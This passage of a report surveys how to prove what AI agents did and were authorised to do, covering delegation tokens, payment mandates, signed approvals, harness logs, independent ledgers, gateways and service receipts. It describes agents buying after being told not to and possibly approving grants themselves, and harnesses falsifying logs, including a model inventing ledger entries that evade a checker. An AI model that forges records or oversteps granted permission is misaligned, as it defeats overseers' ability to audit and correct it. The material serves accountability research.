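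PCAOB's evidence standard likewise generally ranks evidence from a source independent of the company above purely internal evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. If a company gives the auditor electronic records it received from outside, the auditor has to test whether the company modified them or test its controls over them. For the press email, a copy of the receiving mail server's log obtained from the recipient would therefore be stronger evidence than the firm's own export.

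Independence is also a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading it by who conducts the audit, which AI model the auditor relies on and what evidence the auditor uses. Two agents that run on the same model and confirm each other count as one opinion. Claude's review of Anthropic's transcripts would presumably score low on all three measures, however careful it was.

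An independent writer's records can also be wrong without any dishonesty, as Amazon's ordinary web logs would be if they recorded Comet's visits as Chrome's. The assumption about approvals is even less reliable. An authorization server can record which account approved a grant, but perhaps not who was operating that account. An agent working inside a user's logged-in browser might be able to click "approve" itself, and the three logs would then look just as they do for tx-19. Checks on the file alone would not reveal this. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which relies on Zhao's result, tested automatic checks on synthetic decision records, and a false record passed all of them.

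In the model, the audited party never invents actions, but it can record approvals that nobody gave. The proof of the corollary on authorization depends on the party being able to do this. Assuming that no actions are invented seems reasonable for a firm that wants to look compliant, since extra violations in its log would hurt it. But other firms might have reasons to invent them. A supplier that charges per task could record tasks that never happened, and a firm could blame its agent for a document that an employee leaked.

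There is some evidence that people falsify records, but none on how often they invent an agent's actions. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who reported a change in their organisation described it as positive, but some described colleagues falsifying records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments with altered agent logs to show that a second writer's ledger can reveal both what a log leaves out and what it adds. Financial auditors use the test for occurrence partly to catch fictitious sales, a familiar kind of accounting fraud.

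The verdict on the press email depends on this assumption. The gateway's record proves that someone sent the email, but people share the agent's account, and only the agent's own log attributes the email to the agent. If the firm could have invented that log entry, an employee might have sent the email instead. The claim about March would then be undecidable rather than contradicted, unless some other email broke the policy. The Philadelphia tip has the same weakness, since only Anthropic's disclosure connects it to Claude. Nobody seriously doubts the disclosure, because the company had little to gain from a false confession. But this is a judgement about the company's motives, and a checker who relies on it should say so.

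Relaxing an assumption adds possible worlds, and so more ways for a claim to be false without any change in the records. This can only make support harder to reach, so Zhao's three corollaries still hold. The result that one exception is enough to contradict a claim may fail, because it requires the claim to be false in every world that fits the records, and the claim can be true in one of the added worlds.

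### Who should bear the uncertainty

Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is silent, and whether silence should ever count as a violation, but leaves both questions to the reader. The paper's discussion of the lost server log gives part of an answer. Reporting a violation of P-7 in that case would be an error, because the grant is missing from the records but may have existed.

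A missing grant record can still be evidence that an email was unauthorised, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the log records grants. Suppose the agent sent 10,000 emails, 100 of them without a grant, and the log never names a grant for those 100. If the log also omits the grant for 5% of the other 9,900, it contains 595 emails without a named grant, of which only 100, or about 17%, were unauthorised. If the log omits the grant for just 0.1% of the authorised emails, the share rises to about 91%. An email like tx-31 would probably be authorised in the first case and unauthorised in the second, although Zhao's rule returns "undecidable" for both.

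Financial regulation makes a company bear the consequences of missing evidence without assuming what that evidence would have shown. When a company significantly restricts its audit, PCAOB's rules ordinarily require a disclaimer of opinion rather than a finding that the accounts are false. But under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), guidance from the staff of the US securities regulator, accounts with a disclaimer "for any reason" do not meet the filing requirements. The regulator treats the filing as late, and the company can lose the use of simpler forms for selling securities. This applies even if the company lost its records innocently.

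This works because listed companies have to file audited accounts anyway. Nobody has to file proof that a toaster order was authorised, so a dispute over the order needs a different way of allocating the risk. Suppose the shopper denies approving the $140 purchase and the operator has lost the conversation. The operator chose what to log and how long to keep it, and could have stored a copy elsewhere for very little money, so it is usually fairer to put the loss on the operator than on the shopper. Some legal rules shift the burden of proof for similar reasons.

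The argument is weaker if the shopper deleted the only copy from her own phone, or if a privacy law required the operator to erase it. Always counting a missing record against the operator would also invite false claims from anyone who learned that a company had lost its logs, and would encourage companies to keep every private conversation indefinitely. A sensible rule would therefore depend on who controlled the missing record and whether that party had reason to expect someone would need it.

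## Proving that permission was given

In the dispute over the $140 toaster, the main evidence of what the shopper permitted was a conversation that the operator lost. If the shopper had signed a statement of her limits beforehand and the shop had kept a copy, the loss would matter much less.

Permission can be hard to prove even when no records are missing. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes such a dispute. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30, "but do not buy it", and the agent buys one. The shop has an order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate without linking the charge to the task. She may have given the agent access to her shop account weeks earlier, and that access still works. Only the provider had her instruction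 not to buy, so the shop saw an ordinary order.

### Credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose *authenticated delegation*, in which an agent carries its permission with it. A third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the necessary permissions.

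The proposal extends OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in to one service with an account from another. The user signs in to an *OpenID provider*, such as Google, and registers her agent there. The agent then carries three tokens, which are small signed files.

The *user's ID token* is the same kind that people use in everyday logins. The provider signs it, and a shop can learn from it whose account the provider authenticated.

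The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent a patient's whole file, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process, and the doctor relies on its incomplete diagnosis. If the agent had presented an agent-ID token, the portal could have flagged the video for human review. Such a token would also have let Amazon distinguish Comet's Assistant from a customer using Chrome.

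The *delegation token* contains the permission itself. The user signs it, and it includes hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It should also contain an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has cancelled it. A shop that trusts the OpenID provider can verify all this without relying on the agent's operator.

Few shoppers manage their own signing keys, so software would usually sign for them, and an investigator then has to find out who controlled that software. Timing is also a problem. South and colleagues note that an agent could save time by presenting its tokens without the full sign-in procedure, but the service would lose assurance that the tokens are fresh. Someone who checks saved tokens a year later lacks the same assurance.

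### How an authorization server issues a grant

Many websites already use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing their password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) explains how to apply it to agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's working group on software identity adopted the draft and in September 2026 replaced it with a successor labelled AIMS. In the draft's July version, AIMS stands for "Agent Identity Management System", the set of functions that establish who an agent is and what it may do.

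Suppose a shopper wants her assistant to use her account at a shop. The assistant sends her browser to the shop's authorization server, where she signs in and sees what access the assistant is requesting. If she approves, the server sends the assistant a code through the browser. The assistant then proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. The token identifies both the assistant and the shopper.

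The server now has a record of the grant, and the assistant did not write that record. The token's format determines how much an outsider can check without the server. A structured token is a signed file that anyone with the server's public key can verify. An opaque token is a string that the shop can interpret only by asking the server, so it proves little once the server is gone.

Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens where privacy requires revealing as little as possible. They also advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, because a thief could reuse a logged token. Both recommendations are sensible, but they leave an outsider less evidence. A logged hash still helps if somebody else kept the token, because the token can be checked against it.

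Many agents also pause during a task to ask the user for confirmation. Under the July draft, a click like Alvarez's on the press email counts as authorization only if the agent ties it to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can send a request to the user's phone and record her answer.

The draft offers little argument for this rule, but a good one is that an answer from the user's phone leaves the server with a record that the operator may be unable to change. If a click is recorded only in the operator's own log, the only evidence that the user agreed is the operator's word. By the draft's own account, the phone protocol it recommends is poorly suited to cases where an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

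### Mandates for payments

An OAuth grant typically covers access to an account, while the shirt dispute is about a single task. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the shop evidence of that task's limits. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how a user approves a mandate and how a shop checks it.

The agent drafts the mandate, which might include an item and a list of shops. A *trusted surface*, a screen outside the agent's control, shows the draft to the user. If she consents, the software behind that screen creates a signed mandate and passes it to the agent.

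AP2 allows mandates to be signed in two ways. A separate issuer that the shop trusts, perhaps a bank, can give the user a digital credential in advance, and the app holding it signs her mandates. Or the agent's provider can sign with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. The provider's signature is weaker evidence in a dispute with the provider, because a dishonest provider could sign a mandate that the user never saw. But it could not change the mandate unnoticed once the shop had a copy.

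If the user is present, she can approve the exact purchase, which produces a *closed mandate*. AP2's example is a $150 Holland Lop rabbit from a named merchant. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she approves an *open mandate* with constraints. In one AP2 example, the agent may buy a single pair of gold sneakers from one merchant within an hour.

The open mandate also contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds the sneakers, it writes a closed mandate for that transaction, signs it with the matching private key and presents the whole chain to the shop.

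The shop checks the signatures back to the original approval. It confirms that the closed mandate preserves the details fixed in the open one, then tests each constraint. It must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. It returns a signed receipt that shows whether it accepted the mandate and includes the mandate's hash and, if it refused, an error code.

The agent stores the open mandate, the closed mandate and the receipt. The shop also receives the mandates, so the evidence can survive even if the platform disappears or refuses to help. But Luitel points out that AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these files or how anyone can retrieve them.

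Whoever preserves a mandate must also keep the details that the agent revealed. To protect the user's privacy, the agent can show a shop that it is on the user's list of permitted merchants while hiding the other names behind hashes. The hashes alone do not reveal which shops or items the user approved.

In Luitel's case, a shop that required a mandate would have refused the order, because the user had approved only a search. But if a shop does not support mandates, AP2 lets the agent use ordinary checkout instead. A missing mandate is therefore strong evidence against permission only if the shop requires one for every agent purchase and can recognise agents.

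### Three charges for a shirt

Now suppose, in a constructed example, that the user lets the agent buy the shirt. At 9:00 a.m. she approves an open mandate for one shirt with a "price under $30", from Shop A or Shop B, valid until 9:00 p.m. that day. AP2 allows developers to define new types of constraint, and this mandate uses one for the price. The agent might make any one of these purchases:

| Item | Shop | Time | Charge | Verdict |
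|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton shirt | A | 10:15 a.m. | $24.00, with free delivery | Permitted |
| Linen shirt | C | 11:30 a.m. | $22.00, with free delivery | Not permitted |
| Denim shirt | B | 4:40 p.m. | $32.45, including $4.95 for delivery | Undecidable |

The cotton shirt meets every limit. An outsider can confirm this from the mandates, Shop A's receipt and the public keys, as long as the keys are genuine and the user had not cancelled the mandate.

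The linen shirt from Shop C is cheaper, but the mandate does not include that shop. The user might keep the shirt, which could ratify the purchase, but she did not permit the purchase beforehand. Shop C should have refused the mandate.

The denim shirt costs $27.50 without delivery and $32.45 with it. The mandate does not define "price", and the user's original request for "a shirt for less than $30" is no clearer. The records are therefore complete but do not settle whether the purchase was permitted. Shop B's receipt shows that the shop accepted the mandate, but this is evidence only of how its software interpreted the price cap.

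Under AP2, a shop that cannot verify that a purchase meets a constraint returns an error, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact purchase. A mandate that capped the total charge, including tax and delivery, at $30 would have avoided the problem, because software could have compared the charge with the cap and rejected the denim shirt.

South and colleagues argue that plain-language limits are too unreliable to enforce on their own, since the meaning of terms such as "sensitive data" can change with context. They suggest that a language model translate the user's words into precise rules for the user to review. In their example, a user gives an agent access to directories about "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks "financials2023". That rule might leave a folder called "invoices" open, and the user might not notice. South and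 colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can miss such errors, especially in long policies.

Luitel recommends keeping the original request next to the approved rule, so that investigators can find mistakes in the translation. This would help with the invoices folder but not with the denim shirt, where the request itself was ambiguous.

### Signing one exact action

The ambiguity would also disappear if the user approved the $32.45 charge itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, such as an open mandate, from an approval, which confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

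*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes the EMILIA Protocol, a format for approvals. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., published the proposal as an Internet-Draft in June. It is not a standard, and that version expires on December 11, 2026.

In the draft's example, an agent proposes a $2.4 million wire transfer under a policy that requires two approvers. Software writes the transfer details in a fixed format, so that the same details always produce the same hash. It then prepares a request for each approver. The request contains this hash, a hash of the current policy, a 15-minute time limit and a *nonce*, a random value that the system accepts only once.

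Each approver reads the details and signs the hash of her request. Schrock recommends signing with a key held on the approver's own device, which she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. An approver who refuses also signs her refusal. Once both people have approved, the system marks the nonce as used and creates a receipt containing the action, the signatures and a proof from a transparency log.

To check the receipt offline, an outsider needs the log's public key and a trusted checkpoint of the directory that lists the approvers' keys. She then takes six steps:

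1. She recomputes the hash of the action.
2. She confirms that each request contains this hash and the policy's hash, and that each names a different approver.
3. She checks each signature against the approver's key, and checks that the key was valid when the system issued the request.
4. She confirms that enough people approved and that the agent was not one of them.
5. She verifies the proof that the log contains the receipt, along with the log's signature.
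6. She confirms that the signatures and the final commitment fall within the time limit.

If someone later changed the amount to $2.5 million, the first step would expose the change. But the check depends on the directory, and whoever controls the directory could add their own key under an approver's name. Schrock therefore wants the company whose money is at stake, not the approval service, to control the key that signs the directory. This protects the company from the service. The company could still add a key itself, so an outsider in a dispute with it would want a checkpoint of the directory that someone outside the company had saved before the transfer.

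A receipt also does not prove that the money moved. In the strongest version of the design, the payment system checks the approvals before it sends anything. In the weakest, actions go ahead without this check and the receipts are used only for audits, so a transfer could have taken place even if there is no receipt for it.

### Cancelled permissions and stolen keys

Suppose the user cancels her shirt mandate at noon. The cotton shirt bought at 10:15 a.m. was permitted, but a shirt bought at 4:40 p.m. was not. The shop might still have a claim to payment for the later shirt if nobody told it about the cancellation. The mandate file doesn't change when she cancels, and its signature remains valid.

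Schrock notes that a receipt still verifies if the company revokes an approver's key an hour after the approval, because an offline check establishes that the receipt is authentic, not that it is currently valid. An outsider checking a past purchase needs to know whether the permission was in force at that moment, so the evidence bundle needs a signed statement of the mandate's status from close to 4:40 p.m. Without that statement or other evidence of when she cancelled, the outsider cannot rule out that she cancelled before the purchase.

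Short expiry times reduce this uncertainty. An early cancellation could affect up to 12 hours of the shirt mandate but at most one hour of AP2's sneaker mandate. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, partly because such credentials can replace explicit revocation.

An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant with a message waiting in a queue. If the user withdraws her approval or the recipient's contact details change before the message goes out, the earlier approval may no longer cover the message. The investigator needs to know both when the assistant checked for permission and when it sent the message.

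If someone steals a key or token, the possible damage depends on what they took. An ordinary access token typically works for anyone who has it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds one in a log or crash file and uses it to start a transaction for a larger amount. They recommend replacing the access token with one tied to the details of a single transaction for calls between a service's internal components.

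A thief with the agent's private key and the shirt mandate could buy only what the mandate allows. The theft may still be worthwhile if the mandate does not fix a delivery address. A thief with the user's signing key could create a new mandate with no useful limits.

A thief who steals a user's signing key can write any date into a file before signing it. To separate signatures made before the theft from those made afterward, an investigator needs trusted timestamps and archived copies of the old public keys. Even then, a user who regrets a purchase might falsely claim that someone stole her key. A key that works only after a fingerprint check makes this claim less believable but does not refute it.

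### Reuse and chains of agents

The shirt mandate allows one shirt, but a faulty agent could present it to Shops A and B at once and buy one from each. Both shops would see a valid mandate, and both receipts would be accurate. AP2 has the agent reduce its own remaining permission after a successful purchase, which offers little protection if the agent is faulty.

*Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), describes how two simultaneous requests can defeat a spending limit because both are checked against the same balance. It proposes reserving the money from a shared budget before either payment can go ahead. Someone has to maintain the record of that budget while the purchases are happening, because checking a single file later cannot replace it.

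The six-step offline check in Schrock's draft cannot confirm that someone approved an action "exactly once," contrary to the abstract. None of the steps involves searching for another receipt with the same nonce. Two such receipts would prove reuse, but a checker with only one has to trust that the system enforced the single-use rule, or obtain the complete log and search it.

Further problems arise when an agent passes work to other agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) states the basic requirement that each step must narrow the permitted actions. It finds that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks support for longer chains. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) likewise argues that existing tokens suit one organisation's systems and a few steps.

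Suppose the user permits purchases of up to $30 from Shops A and B. Her assistant passes the task to a purchasing agent, with permission to spend up to $50 at Shops B and C. The purchasing agent may do only what both permissions allow, which is to spend up to $30 at Shop B. Schrock uses the same rule and recommends no more than two steps of delegation. If the purchasing agent spends $40 at Shop B and shows only the permission the assistant gave it, the shop won't see that the purchase exceeds the user's limit.

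An outsider who has the user's original limit can show that the $40 purchase exceeded it, even without the other permissions in the chain. To show that a $25 purchase was permitted, she needs every permission in the chain, because a missing one may have set a lower limit. A single uncooperative company in the chain can therefore prevent her from confirming that a purchase was permitted.

Narrowing each permission does not control the total either. If the assistant gives two purchasing agents $30 each, neither has more than the user allowed, but together they can spend $60. Zhou and Zhang discuss a system that tracks budgets and past actions to prevent such combinations. The system can guarantee this only if it decides on requests one at a time, much as Blackburn and colleagues' remedy does.

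### Approval without understanding

A genuine signature on the right file does not prove that the approver knew what she was signing. Schrock considers this the most serious risk in the protocol. An approver's screen might show a transfer of $2,400 while her key signs one for $2.4 million. The draft requires the signing software to generate the display from the same data it hashes. For transactions above a threshold the company sets, the approver must also see the amount and recipient on a second display that the approval service does not control.

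The receipt preserves the action that the approver signed, so a checker can compare it with the payment the bank made. This comparison could catch the case that Blackburn and colleagues describe, in which two people approve a payment on a screen that does not match the file later sent to the bank. Schrock also says that the receipt makes any difference between the displayed action and the executed one detectable afterward, which is too strong because the receipt does not preserve what the screen showed. If the screen displayed $2,400 but the signed file and the payment were both for $2.4 million, the receipt would pass every check. An investigator would need separate evidence of the display, such as a record from the second device.

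People also approve things without reading them. South and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead users to approve them without proper review. In the draft, Schrock proposes reserving signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions and monitoring how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. Schrock also suggests testing approvers, with their consent, by deliberately displaying something that doesn't match the action they are asked to approve.

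An investigator could use similar data. If an approver signed 200 requests in ten minutes, she averaged three seconds on each, which suggests she read very little. An investigator cannot see this pattern from one receipt. In Schrock's example, an approver signed the wire transfer 3 minutes and 35 seconds after the system issued the request. She may have spent that time checking the recipient's account number, or she may have been away from her desk and approved the transfer as soon as she saw the notification.

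## Proving what the agent did

Even if both approvers read the $2.4 million wire transfer carefully before signing, their receipt shows only what they permitted. An outsider needs a separate record to establish what the agent did, and that record's value as evidence depends heavily on who wrote it.

### What an action record must contain

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. In their example, an office agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and emails the result on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have.

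*Action recoverability* means that the record contains the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. A log may include the fact that the agent queried the customer database but omit the query and the data returned. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record separately from the share of necessary details that survive for each action.

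*Lifecycle coverage* concerns what happened around an action. The agent may have first tried to send a different email, been stopped by a policy check, rewritten the text and obtained an employee's approval on the second attempt. A log of only successful actions would show one email, so the auditor could not tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the rules.

*Policy checkability* means that the record contains the details a particular rule depends on. *Responsibility attribution* means that the record traces each action back, through any other agents and tools, to whoever started the task. *Evidence integrity* has four grades, from lowest to highest: logs that anyone can edit unnoticed, append-only logs, hash chains and signed records.

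*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, sets similar requirements for the receipt that records each action. The receipt must name the tool, its parameters and the time, along with the user, the service account and the agent. It must also include the decision to allow or deny the action, the policy behind that decision, any human approval, the outcome, and a signature that an outsider can verify offline.

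Legal questions can require still more detail in the log. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a log cannot establish that protected data left a company if it shows only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it. The log must also show what kind of data the message contained and whether the channel led outside the company.

Nian and colleagues also report that a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws rather than gaps in records, so they are only indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit.

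A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each call, but the record does not trace the full chain of delegation.

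The third set is for cases where the logs are gone. The method hides statistical marks in the text that each agent generates, and an auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. But someone has to build in the marks beforehand, and an auditor can't tell from them whether anyone authorised the action a passage describes.

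All three tools come from the researchers themselves, who have not yet combined them in a complete audit of one system. Their integrity scale gives its top grade to signed records even if the operator's own software signs them, so a record that was false from the start can get the top grade.

### When the harness is the only writer

*Hearsay* examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, to test how much a record can prove when only the harness writes it. In all sixteen, the harness alone wrote the record, including the append-only logs that three of them kept. The other thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

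A language model scored the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a different company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework with an independently checkable record. The survey covered only software with public source code, so it excluded products such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody changed the records after they were written.

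Records can also be misleading without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a reply contains more than one, the harness rejects it, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, unmodified SWE-agent saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. A log could therefore omit an agent's request to delete a folder.

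Careful reading did not solve the problem. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one passage in each copy. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three other models then read the records one at a time, and twenty people read the copies, with three judging each copy.

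| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Even the 5% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if alterations were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records have been altered. Claude would flag about 49 of those and 495 of the 9,900 unaltered records, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

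Omissions were harder still to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14). Newer models may be better at spotting awkward edits, but no reader can recover a reply that left no trace in the file.

The models were nevertheless useful for diagnosis. Given the record, they identified the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. But they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. An investigator could use a model to find the important passages in a long log, but should not rely on it to judge whether those passages are true.

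### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second record, the *ledger*, which a separate process writes where the harness cannot reach it. The process logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program the harness starts, and every file that changes. The researchers also chained the entries and had a public service timestamp the latest one.

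Software then compares the two records. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's log, and an entry found only in the log was invented or rewritten. Financial auditors use the same two-way test to check completeness and occurrence.

In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. With only 84 clean records, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

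In an earlier test, the results depended heavily on the comparison's rules. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of the 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. Adding exceptions left only one false alarm, but the researchers added them after seeing the records.

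In another test, a model was given the rules and asked to invent entries that would pass. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the software checked only whether the sentence had occurred at all. After a one-line fix allowed each ledger entry to be used to verify only one log entry, the model failed in all 50 attempts of a second round.

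The most difficult case was a harness that falsified both what the model saw and what the log recorded. The researchers changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached either one, so both records of the conversation contained the same false line. The other half of the ledger still exposed the change because it showed that the test program had ended with an error code. The comparison detected the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

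The results are strong, but the ledger was kept in a sandbox that the researchers controlled. They tested five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and assumed that the one operator was honest. If a shopping agent works for weeks across several companies' servers, there is no single place to put such a ledger.

The ledger can also miss limits that the user placed on the agent's authority. The comparison does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, because nobody else witnesses them. Suppose a user types "find a shirt, but do not buy it" and a faulty harness passes on only "find a shirt". The ledger and the log would agree, but both would lack the instruction not to buy. A signed mandate or the user's own copy of the conversation would have to supply it.

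### Gateways

A company is more likely to have a *gateway*, a program through which its agents' tool calls must pass. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested one component of such a system, the service that decides whether each call may go ahead. In Shaw's example, the service allows an agent to refund $450, and a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The customer has been paid, but the company has no record of who authorised the refund. The hash chain still verifies, because losing the last entries only shortens it.

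Shaw's system avoids this by saving each decision to disk before it answers the agent. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error. Shaw made 70 test runs with almost 156,000 requests in total, and most runs included a deliberate fault such as a crashed database, a frozen network or a full disk. Every decision that reached a client was in the record. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before it had written them to disk, crashes in five runs lost seven decisions, yet every chain still passed verification.

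The record lists only decisions, though, so a permitted action may never have happened. In 287 cases the system recorded a decision but the client received no answer. Another 4,548 answers came after the two-second deadline, when the client would already have stopped waiting. An auditor who counted every "allow" as a completed refund would overcount refunds.

The protection also depends on how the client is set to act when the decision service does not respond. It can either refuse the action or carry it out and note the gap in a local journal, and by default it carries it out. Saving every decision first also slows the system. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became long.

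Shaw assumes that the operator is honest. An administrator could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covers them, and in Shaw's exports up to several hundred entries at a time were not covered. If the dispute is with the operator, someone else would need to run the gateway or regularly receive its checkpoints.

### The model provider

If the operator rents its model from another company, that company may already have an independent record of the model calls. *Hearsay* retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with pre-committed rules. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same results whether it used the copies or the ledger. An operator that rewrote its own ledger could not have changed the provider's copies.

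The provider's copy is probably the most practical second record for many agents, because it requires no new software at the shop or on the user's computer. But the provider sees only what the harness sends, so its copy can prove that the model asked to buy a $140 toaster, but not that the harness placed the order or that the user's words reached the model intact.

The researchers looked up each copy by its call identifier. An outsider without the identifiers or access to the operator's account would need the provider's help, and the provider may refuse or delete its copies. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, there is no outside provider. In the Philadelphia case, the provider was Anthropic, which also ran the test.

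### The owner's own machine

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. Data protection law already lets people see the data others hold about them, and Zhang extends the idea to actions software takes on their behalf.

Zhang's system, PunkGo, is a small program on the user's computer that agents must go through to act. It checks each proposed action against the agent's permissions and a resource budget, and can wait for the user's approval. It then adds the action to a log stored as a Merkle tree. A typical action took at most 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second, which is more than enough for one person. The proof that a log of 10,000 entries contains a given action was 448 bytes.

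Such a log would free a user from depending on the platform's records, but it has three important gaps. An agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then reports hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the report, not whether it is true, so a faulty agent could report a command that it never ran.

PunkGo also does not record the actions it rejects. In one test it logged all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones. Zhang's reasons are that a rejected action changes nothing and that the budget is meant to discourage repeated attempts. But if an agent tried five times to open a forbidden folder before finding another way in, an investigator would want to see the failed attempts.

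Finally, anyone with full administrator rights can stop the program, edit its database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. If she shows a shop a log showing that she never ordered the toaster, the shop has little reason to believe it unless an outsider received a checkpoint before the dispute, which is why Zhang proposes publishing checkpoints. If the agent runs on a company's servers, as many commercial agents do, there is nothing for the owner's machine to record.

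### Receipts from the receiving service

The shop that sells the toaster receives the order but does not work for the agent's operator. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that services in this position issue receipts through a protocol called Sello. Figuera compares Sello to Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' iPhones report a lost tag's location in a form only the tag's owner can read.

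Sello relies on *public-key encryption*, which also uses a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a file, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The agent's owner, normally the principal, creates the pair and keeps the private key.

The agent carries an access token that contains the owner's public key and a list of public logs. The token's issuer signs both, so the operator cannot substitute its own key without invalidating the signature. The shop therefore knows whose key to use even if it has never heard of the owner.

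When the agent places an order, the shop verifies the token and carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or was refused. The shop encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs the result with its own private key and submits it to a transparency log. A short unencrypted header identifies the shop's key, the log and the hash of the token.

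To find her receipts later, the owner computes the hash of the token and asks each log for matching entries. She then checks each one:

1. She confirms that the receipt names the log that returned it.
2. She verifies the proof that the log contains the receipt.
3. She looks up the shop's public key in a registry and checks the signature.
4. She decrypts the receipt with her private key and reads it.

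Sello dates each receipt by when the log accepted it, to stop a thief with the shop's signing key from backdating receipts. Once the shop revokes the key, owners reject any receipt the log accepts from then on, but receipts accepted earlier remain valid.

The cryptography takes little computing time and storage. On an Apple laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A complete receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of computing time. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these timings leave out the delay of sending receipts to a real log.

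The receipt stays small because it contains hashes instead of the order itself. It might prove that a shop accepted some request at 4:40 p.m., but not that the request was for a $140 toaster. To show that, the owner also needs the order in its exact original form, from the agent's log or the shop, so she can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. Sello lets services add fields, and including the price and the item would make receipts far more useful in a dispute.

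She also needs the original token. If the operator has the only copy and won't hand it over, she cannot compute the hash she needs to find her receipts. She could still download the whole log and try her private key on every entry, but this becomes impractical as the log grows.

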